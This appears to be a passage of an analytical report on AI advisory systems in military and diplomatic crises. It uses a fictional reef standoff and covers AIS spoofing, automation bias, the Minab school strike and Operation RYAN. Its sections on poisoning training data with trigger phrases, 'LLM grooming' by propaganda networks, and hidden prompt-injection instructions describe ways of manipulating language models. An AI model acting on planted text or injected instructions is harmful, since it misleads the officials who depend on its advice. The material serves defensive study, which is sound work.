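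Sometimes the exercise shows that a disagreement doesn't matter. If every ministry gave coercion a weight between 0.6 and 0.9, all of them would prefer the frigate to the patrol and would not need to agree on the exact weight. Ministers can rule out some options without using weights. A written protest that scores 35 for coercion and 60 for cohesion is worse than the joint patrol on both, so no minister who accepts the scores has a reason to choose it.

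A written list also makes omissions easier to spot. If officials had circulated a scoring sheet before the attack on Iran, an energy ministry or a Gulf ally might have asked why it left out the strait. Somebody would still have had to think of the strait, and the officials would have had to show the sheet to people outside their own circle.

An explicit measure of success can still be the wrong one to maximise, as the body count was in Vietnam. Ministers can also exaggerate the weights they give their goals to shift an average in their favour, as the foreign ministry could in the reef dispute. Any number they write down may reach a newspaper or an enemy, and a minister who has put a figure on soldiers' lives will not want to defend it in public.

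The software can avoid some of these problems by showing where the ranking changes instead of making a single recommendation. For the reef, it would report that the frigate ranks above the patrol when coercion has a weight above 0.53, and below it when the weight is lower. It would list the neutral delivery separately, as the only option that passes both minimum tests. The ministers would only have to tell one another whether their weight for coercion was above or below 0.53, not the exact figure, and whether they agreed with the minimums.

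## Adversaries who manipulate the inputs

Southland's ministers could agree on every weight and still choose badly, because Northland may have falsified the software's data about the reef. An adversary who falsifies data can choose which mistake the software makes and when, whereas the mistakes a model makes because the world has changed since its training are accidental.

Information passes through several stages before it reaches the cabinet as a recommendation, and Northland could interfere at any of them:

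| Stage | What an adversary can alter | At the reef |
|---|---|---|
| Events | What his forces visibly do | Six ships leave in daylight and return at night |
| Sensor readings | What instruments report | A false signal shows a tanker that doesn't exist |
| Published text | What websites and institutes report | Three news sites carry the same invented story |
| Training data | What a language model learned earlier | Planted web pages treat the reef as Northland's |
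| Retrieved documents | What the model finds when asked a question | A search about the garrison finds only Northland's websites |
| Hidden instructions | What the model treats as its orders | A captured memo tells the model to play down the threat |

An adversary has to give up some control over the effect to reach more users. Text planted to get into a model's training data may affect all the model's users, but the adversary can't be sure that developers will include it or what the model will learn from it. A document planted for the software to retrieve during a crisis affects fewer people, but it can address the exact question the cabinet is asking.

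### False ships in the Strait of Hormuz

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The system is meant to prevent collisions, but analysts and their software also use it to map shipping. Interference with satellite navigation can make a ship report the wrong position, and false broadcasts can add ships that do not exist to the map.

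Within a day of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, interference had disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Strait of Hormuz and made some appear to be at airports or a nuclear power plant (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). In March, ships falsely appeared to be heading for the strait in straight lines. The tracking platform MarineTraffic recognised the error because the tracks didn't match the headings the ships reported (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). By November, the jamming affected up to 1,000 ships a day (Harding, 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*).

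Armed forces jam satellite signals mainly to disrupt drones and missiles, and Hunt notes that commercial ships were not the target, so most of this interference probably wasn't meant to mislead analysts. But software that takes in a false position produces the same error whether or not anyone intended it.

The tanker *Khat Shekan*, Persian for "Line Breaker", looks more like deliberate deception. In late November, tracking sites showed it as a very large Iranian oil tanker that had sailed past the American naval blockade. The ship had no track record, according to Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the monitoring group TankerTrackers declared it nonexistent within hours and that satellite images showed no such vessel.

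A second kind of sensor exposed the trick within a few hours, but even that could be too long in a crisis. At about the same time, President Trump threatened to sink any Iranian ship that tried to breach the blockade, and a program that relied on AIS alone would have reported that one had just succeeded.

Older forms of concealment also work against image-recognition software. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian drone maker says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?* repeats a claim that Iran painted life-size aircraft on the ground to attract bombs, but neither the United States nor Israel has confirmed hitting one.

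### Three reports from one source

Published text is cheaper to falsify than a fleet's movements, and an adversary can make one false story look like several. Suppose Southland's analysts put the chance of an attack this week at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three news sites then report that Northland's navy is loading ammunition. Such a report is four times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. If the three sites learned this independently, each report multiplies the odds by 4:

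1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, which is a probability of 64 ÷ 73, or about 88%

If all three copied one source, the analysts really have only one report:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%

If Northland planted the story, and would have done so whether or not it meant to attack, the reports are not evidence either way, and the probability of an attack stays at 10%.

Analysts will often be unsure whether the sites relied on the same source. Suppose a source reports ammunition loading before 80% of attacks and in 20% of ordinary weeks, which gives the same ratio of 4. If there is a one-in-ten chance that all three sites relied on one source, the probability of an attack falls from 88% to about 69%. If the chance is even, it falls to about 41%. It falls this much because three independent sources would all give a false alarm in only 0.8% of ordinary weeks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2),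 while three copies of one source would do so in 20% of them.

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language articles and matched about 19% of them to a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared owners and syndication. They then tested whether language models count copies as extra evidence. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted:

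| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation, and the warning had almost no effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four, rejected every claim that came with the warning. But it accepted all 80 claims when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% with a note that they were rewrites of one story. The models couldn't check claims about invented people, so believing a single report wasn't necessarily an error. The error was becoming more confident when the same report appeared again.

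This is a laboratory result from a small company's preprint, and none of the four models is current. Newer models may do better, but they would still need information about which reports share a source, and an adversary won't provide it.

### Planted text in training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an adversary can affect a language model without a vast amount of poisoned text, even though developers train these models on so much text. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

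The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The result was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

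Press accounts sometimes stretch this finding. Centrum.cz reported in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. The experiment tested a narrow reaction to a phrase that appears almost nowhere else. A false claim about Northland's president would have to compete with thousands of genuine articles about him, so it would probably need far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar attack. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed, so 250 may not hold generally.

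Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to political influence in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimated that text aimed at other people's web pages had about a 0.13% chance per page of reaching a training set, after allowing for pages that accept no outside text and for developers' filters. That chance is small, but it applies across a very large web. They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' preferences shifted. After later training on clean examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers simulated the planting to avoid harming real websites.

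All this evidence comes from laboratories. Poisoned training data is also of little use in a sudden crisis, because the adversary has to plant it before the model is trained, perhaps a year or more ahead. Northland could use it to promote an old claim to the reef, but not to spread a lie about this week's supply boat.

### The Pravda network

An adversary who wants a chatbot to repeat a lie about this week's events would do better to target the documents it retrieves when it searches the web. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites run from Moscow that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported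 that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suspected the network was really aimed at machines. The group called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 questions of their own to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

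They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else has been published. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from ten questions about obscure details. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers, none of which cited Pravda.

Grooming and data voids can both explain why chatbots repeat lies, though *LLMs grooming or data voids?* presents them as competing explanations. An adversary planting a lie would choose a subject that nobody else covers, so successful planting would also produce citations on obscure subjects. Lawfare attributes some failures to thin coverage and others to deliberate seeding. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes leaked documents, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a sanctioned Russian contractor set monthly quotas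 for influencing AI systems. The quotas are evidence of intent, but they don't show that the contractor succeeded.

Later tests have produced very different rates, largely because their questions differed. The Global Disinformation Index picked subjects with thin coverage and found that two models repeated contested or false pro-Kremlin claims in about 70% of their answers (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one answer in six supported the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). None of these rates measures how often ordinary questions get false answers.

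The results of the largest field study fit neither explanation well. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often in answers about well-documented subjects. The rate didn't rise before the vote, though it might have if someone had been running an influence campaign.

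In Latvia, the language of the question mattered much more than covertly planted content. The Latvian answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. Southland's analysts have good reason to ask about Northland's president in his own language, because they would get more detail about him, but they would also get more of his government's version of events.

### An institute built for citation

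An adversary may gain more from inventing an authority than from creating another news site. The International Burke Institute presents itself as an Israel-based community of experts. It publishes research papers and an index of countries' sovereignty that praises Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published in September 2026, the institute listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Much of the institute's academic work seems to be copied and misattributed.

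A week earlier, OpenAI had linked the institute to a group in Russia that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic platforms. The institute disputes the press reporting on OpenAI's findings, but its statement didn't address UNICEF's denial that the two are partners. The institute's website still claims the partnership.

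Few people saw most of the posts, and the Council gives no example of an AI system or a government using the index. Experiments suggest why someone might still build such an institute. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models adopted a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert or reference work than when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models barely adjusted to a source's actual reliability. The two results are compatible if models respond to a description of authority without checking whether the source is reliable.

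An invented index could also enter a crisis model without passing through a chatbot. StateSim's builders import country data automatically from public databases, and a statistical model will accept any column of numbers. A disputed entry in a shared database can spread widely even if nobody planted it. Lautman reports that three chatbots drew Crimea as part of Russia, and a Ukrainian engineer traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that many programs use. Lautman considers the entry part of a Russian effort, but it may simply reflect Natural Earth's stated policy of drawing borders according to who controls the territory.

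### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and source material. A sentence in a document can therefore work as a command, as Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated against real applications in 2023.

People have since used hidden instructions outside the laboratory. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with concealed text telling AI reviewers to assess them favourably. The finding does not show whether any reviewer's software followed the instructions. Developers now train models to ignore such text, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that they may never eliminate the problem.

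Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to manipulated inputs because much of their work is reading what an adversary has written. A company can tell its software to avoid suspicious websites, but Southland's analysts want theirs to read every Northland ministry's site and every captured memo. A hidden instruction in one of these sources might make the model leave a paragraph out of a summary, and the minister reading it would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

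### Has anyone deceived a real crisis system?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an adversary misleading an AI system that was advising a government in a crisis. The worst known failure linked to such a system, the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, seems to have had another cause. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said that analysts had failed to update a target list compiled by people. O'Connor mentions outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Neither account suggests that Iran planted false information.

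The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because governments keep these systems secret and the victim of a successful deception may never discover it. Field evidence shows that people falsify ship positions, flood the web with slanted text and invent institutes, and that ordinary chatbots sometimes repeat the results. It is unknown whether the same methods would work on a government system with its own data and trained analysts.

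### A leader who knows he is being modelled

Northland's president can distort the forecasts of Southland's software by changing his own behaviour, without touching its computers. Suppose the software has learned that naval fuel tankers leave port before 80% of attacks and in 10% of other weeks. Starting from a 10% chance of attack, it raises its estimate to 47% when the tankers sail and lowers it to about 2% when they don't.

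If the president learns of this rule, he can use it in two ways. He can fuel his fleet by some other route, so that the software reports a 2% risk on the eve of an attack. Or he can send the tankers out every week and do nothing else. The software would report 47% each time, and Southland's officers would eventually stop paying attention. If the software kept learning from the quiet weeks, it would correctly give the tankers less weight, and Southland would lose its warning sign.

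Egypt did something similar before attacking Israel in October 1973. It repeatedly mobilised troops and held exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel responded to one alarm that spring with an expensive partial mobilisation, and no attack came. In October many Israeli officers took the real preparations for another exercise. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, on military decision software, argues that adversaries will act deceptively, which can quickly make the data used to train machine learning systems obsolete.

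Adversaries can also manipulate a simulated leader, because modellers build it largely from the real leader's public statements. A president who wanted to seem reckless could fill his speeches with threats and wait for modellers to add them to his profile. He would know to try this because the CIA has publicised its virtual presidents. If Southland used a commercial language model, Northland could run the same crisis on it and see which gestures made the simulated president look dangerous. There is no public evidence that any leader has done this.

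Such acting is risky because the president's own admirals may take threats meant for a foreign computer seriously, and a convincing show of aggression could provoke Southland into firing first. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can send as easily when they are false as when they are true, from indices, which observers trust because they seem hard to fake. By this distinction, a speech is a signal and moving half the navy is an index. Jervis added that governments will try to manipulate an index once they know others rely on it.

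Suspecting manipulation can also lead to mistakes. If Southland assumes that the president is trying to manipulate its software, it may dismiss a sincere offer of talks as another attempt.

### Are human analysts harder to fool?

The most famous deceptions fooled people. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England so that Germany would expect the main attack near Calais. Germany's agents in Britain sent reports that supported the story, but the British controlled those agents, so the seemingly separate reports came from one source. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings.

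American analysts made the same mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though no hostile government was behind the deception. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories, all from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up the claims. Analysts can also mislead themselves, as Soviet officers did in Operation RYAN, their search for signs of a Western nuclear attack.

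False information also seems more likely to mislead both people and language models when it fits their existing expectations. German commanders already expected a landing near Calais before the Allies encouraged the idea. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted another system's error more often when it matched a wrong answer that was already plausible to them. An adversary who can query the same model can look for those plausible errors in advance, which isn't possible with a human analyst.

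Software also makes errors more uniform. If ten analysts read a planted story, two might doubt it, but ten copies of one model will tend to react alike. But a program can compare a story with a million others in minutes, which no analyst could do.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to record provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and who has handled it since. A summary for Southland's cabinet could then show that all three ammunition stories rest on one unnamed official. Intelligence services often can't supply this record, because they protect their agents by hiding their identities even from the services' own analysts. Two reports from the same agent may therefore look independent.

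Software can also look for shared origins. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a check that traces each source's support to its origin and counts sources with the same origin only once. In one of their tests with real articles, Metales and colleagues showed each model just one report from each group of copies. The share of planted lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

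The filter is easy to evade, though. Text matching caught none of the copies that another AI had reworded. A second method, which compared the names in each article, caught most of those rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from a shared source. Neither method can detect outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

GDI proposes a list of hostile state sites for models to exclude. Excluding them suits a chatbot for voters better than it suits a cabinet, which needs to know what Northland's state television broadcasts. Southland could keep those sites in its system but label them, and use them as evidence of what Northland's government claims rather than of what has happened.

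A stricter option is to isolate the system from the open web and give it only data that officials have checked. This would keep out planted articles and most hidden instructions, but checked data can go out of date, as the official target list did in the Minab strike. The school had a public website, and Albergotti notes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. People need to keep correcting the data in a closed system, and they may fall behind just when events speed up.

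Designers can limit the damage from hidden instructions by not letting the model send messages, change records or issue orders. They can also hire people to try to fool the system before anyone relies on it. CSET warns that making AI more robust tends to reduce its performance in other ways. For example, a system that flags every unconfirmed ship as possibly fake will also flag some real ones.

Detecting manipulation can create a new danger. If Southland's officials find a planted document in their system halfway through the standoff, they have to ask what else Northland has altered and whether the tampering is preparation for war. CSET argues that such a discovery could push leaders who already expect a conflict towards deliberate escalation. Southland would be safer if its officials had decided beforehand how to manage without the system, for instance by keeping a separate paper record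 of what their patrols have seen.

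## How officials use and misuse the advice

Even if Northland has altered nothing and the software's advice is sound, Southland's cabinet can still make a bad decision with it. Suppose the system correctly estimates a 20% chance that Northland will fire on an escort. Under the scores the cabinet agreed earlier, that risk is high enough to rank talks above sending the frigate. But an aide writes "unlikely" in a one-page brief, the ministers take this as the reassurance they had hoped for, and they send the frigate. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this error.

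### Wrong advice followed, right advice refused

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's recordings showed a plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code while crew members reported a descending fighter. Psychologists call the refusal of good machine advice "algorithm aversion".

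Automation bias, the opposite error, contributed to two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to a mistake by an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its settings.

Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors by surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an adviser gave its identification after the participant had answered, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied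 whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this.

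But switching isn't always a mistake. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about a third of the maximum for AI background. Participants deferred to humans too, and when the adviser had been extensively tested, they switched more often for a human than for an AI.

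Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8% | 18% |
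| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last row is probably misleading in suggesting that people refuse good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which would produce about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Such a cadet had no reason to switch, and the analysis would count this as rejecting correct advice.

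The finding about wrong advice holds up better. Cadets were more often right at first, so bad advice had more chances to mislead them, but it misled them less often than it did the public. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that military education explains it, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many more people.

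In both experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. In Maven, analysts may see the coloured box before they have formed a view, so they may defer to it more. Participants also chose between only two labels, and the advice came without the reasons that a language model would give. There seem to be few published experiments in which serving officials or officers take a language model's advice during a simulated crisis.

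A more accurate system may also get less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch half the errors, so errors get through in 5% of cases. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 6%, but users check less carefully and catch only a tenth of the errors, the share that gets through rises to 5.4% of cases.

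### Advice that agrees with its reader

Officials may accept or refuse advice depending on whether they like it. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, looked at this in a workshop with former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups played the same fictional nuclear crisis three times on a prototype simulator. The first round had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and group discussion. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added an AI tool that flagged where bias might enter the group's reasoning but did not recommend a decision.

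Group members took the simulator's AI output as confirmation when it matched their expectations, but when it contradicted them, they were more likely to set it aside than to ask what assumptions it was based on. Participants also noticed that clear graphs made an output look rigorous, and that the timing of an alert could change what a group discussed next.

Pogrebna and Paul give no number of participants and no results for each round, so readers can't tell whether the bias warnings improved anything. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so the effect of the warnings would be hard to separate from the effect of practice. Much of the material is participants' views on how real leaders would behave. The selective trust they describe is plausible, but the workshop doesn't measure how common or strong it is.

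An official who accepts a sound system's advice only when it agrees with him can become overconfident. For example, Southland's defence minister thinks there is a 60% chance that Northland is bluffing, and he consults a system that is right 70% of the time. He should raise his estimate to 78% if the system's answer is "bluff" and lower it to 39% if the answer is "not a bluff". The answer will be "bluff" 54% of the time, so if he used the system properly, his average estimate would stay at 60%. If he ignores the system whenever it disagrees with him, his estimate ends at either 78% or 60%, and his average estimate rises to about 70% without justification.

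Language models can produce the same result even when the user doesn't select among answers, because they tend to adapt their answers to the beliefs and wishes in the question. The defence minister asks how Southland can get the supply boat through, while the foreign minister asks how it can avoid a clash over the boat. Each gets a competent plan and brings it to the cabinet as the system's advice. Nobody has asked whether Southland should evacuate the garrison, so the cabinet doesn't discuss it. A secretary could at least show the cabinet how much of the advice came from the wording by asking the system both ministers' questions and then a third that mentioned neither aim.

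### Who spends the time that software saves

Officials can use the time saved by faster analysis to check more or to do more. Suppose 40 analysts have 24 hours to prepare air strikes, a total of 960 working hours. Preparing a target by hand takes four hours, so they can prepare 240. Software cuts this to ten minutes. The same 240 targets now take 40 hours, which leaves nearly four hours to check each one. If the commander asks for 1,000 targets instead, the analysts have about 48 minutes to check each one. At 5,760 targets, they have no time left for checking.

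Southland's cabinet faces a similar choice when software writes a briefing in ten minutes instead of a day. It could use the saved day to telephone Northland's trade ministry, or it could decide that evening. Deciding that evening becomes more tempting if ministers believe Northland's government has fast software too.

AI advice can slow decisions down. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, hosted a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. That delay might be valuable in a three-week standoff but dangerous in an air raid.

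### The strike on the Minab school

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT.

The error began years before the war. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The note went into a separate system, and the main targeting database continued to list the site as military.

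Reports disagree about what AI contributed to targeting. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Neither report establishes that AI selected the school, which could have reached the target list without AI because people had recorded the site as military for years.

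Bloomberg's sources make a different accusation, that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the sources are right, this was an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has not alerted them. The aircraft experiments did not test for that kind of error.

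These claims come from anonymous officials. Albergotti, whose sources blamed people rather than AI in March, reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for satellite images to be compared for changes. Both accounts can be true, because people choose whether to rely on software to catch mistakes. In July, AP (2026) found that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings, and the internal report was still unpublished in mid-October.

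Nobody has shown that the school would have been safe without Maven. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, its databases still listed the embassy at an old address, and no AI was involved. At Minab, Maven may have changed how much time people had to notice an error. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. But it was the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault that shortened the time for finalising targets, and staff cuts had weakened the teams that protect civilians. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

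Responsibility for the strike is therefore hard to assign, because each party could point to a check that someone else should have made. The analyst had recorded the changes, the database staff had not received them, and some planners expected the software to detect the problem. The software's maker said this was not its job, and people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data.

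Several reviewers also give less protection than their number suggests. If four people investigate independently and each catches 70% of outdated entries, fewer than 1% get past all four (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all four consult the same outdated database, they will approve every such entry. According to Zee News, Palantir added tools after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have already found some anomalies. Software might therefore have helped to prevent the error if somebody had used it for this check beforehand.

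In a political crisis, the same gap could arise over a judgement instead of a location. Suppose Southland's intelligence service supplies a profile of Northland's president, a contractor builds the simulation, an analyst runs it, and a minister reads that escalation is unlikely. Unless one named person has to state and defend a view of what the president will do, the cabinet may act on a judgement that nobody has made.

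### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced a worldwide Soviet search for signs of war. He feared that the United States might be planning a surprise nuclear strike, though no war was coming. The search was called RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack".

Much of what is known comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and from *KGB: The Inside Story* (1990), which he wrote with the historian Christopher Andrew. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a list of things to watch for: lit windows and extra cars at government buildings at night, contacts between the state and church leaders or bankers, and changes in blood donation. The list included the price paid to blood donors, although Britain doesn't pay them.

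According to Gordievsky, his colleagues did not believe an attack was near but feared for their careers if they sent nothing. They reported the items on the list, and the reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. The list had no place for an officer's opinion that the lights were on because of ordinary office work. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later called the exercise a burdensome waste of time, but he had carried out the orders.

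The KGB also had a computer model, described in a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a single score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet leaders reportedly felt safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The score measured Soviet weakness, not whether Ronald Reagan intended to attack, but leaders who already expected an attack could easily mistake a low score for evidence that one was coming.

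In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. American intelligence agencies judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, but the Advisory Board later concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles agrees with the agencies in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), and argues that RYAN was still under construction in 1983. A KGB catalogue of 292 warning indicators in East German files gives his argument some support, because it dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise.

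### Can a scenario help cause the crisis it describes?

Some scholars of nuclear strategy argue that AI-generated scenarios could feed back into real crises. For example, software used by one country, Southland, might produce a vivid, detailed account of a coming attack by its rival, Northland. Southland raises its alert level, Northland's software classifies this as preparation for war, and Northland raises its alert level too. Southland's software then treats Northland's alert as confirmation of the original scenario.

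Whether this gets out of hand depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that each government has independent evidence that justifies a 10% estimate of attack. Each then adds a fraction k of the other's estimate, because it can see the alerts that the other's fear produces. The estimates settle where

estimate = 10% + k × estimate, or 10% ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, both governments end up putting the chance of an attack at 20%. With k at 0.8 they put it at 50%, and at 0.9 both are certain of an attack, although the evidence never supported a probability above 10%.

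RYAN is good evidence that a loop of this kind can form inside one organisation. Headquarters asked for warning signs, received them because it had asked, and became more worried. But the loop did not close between the two sides. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert during Able Archer and advised against raising American readiness in response, so k was close to zero on the American side that week. No public evidence shows that the computer's score changed any Soviet decision about the exercise.

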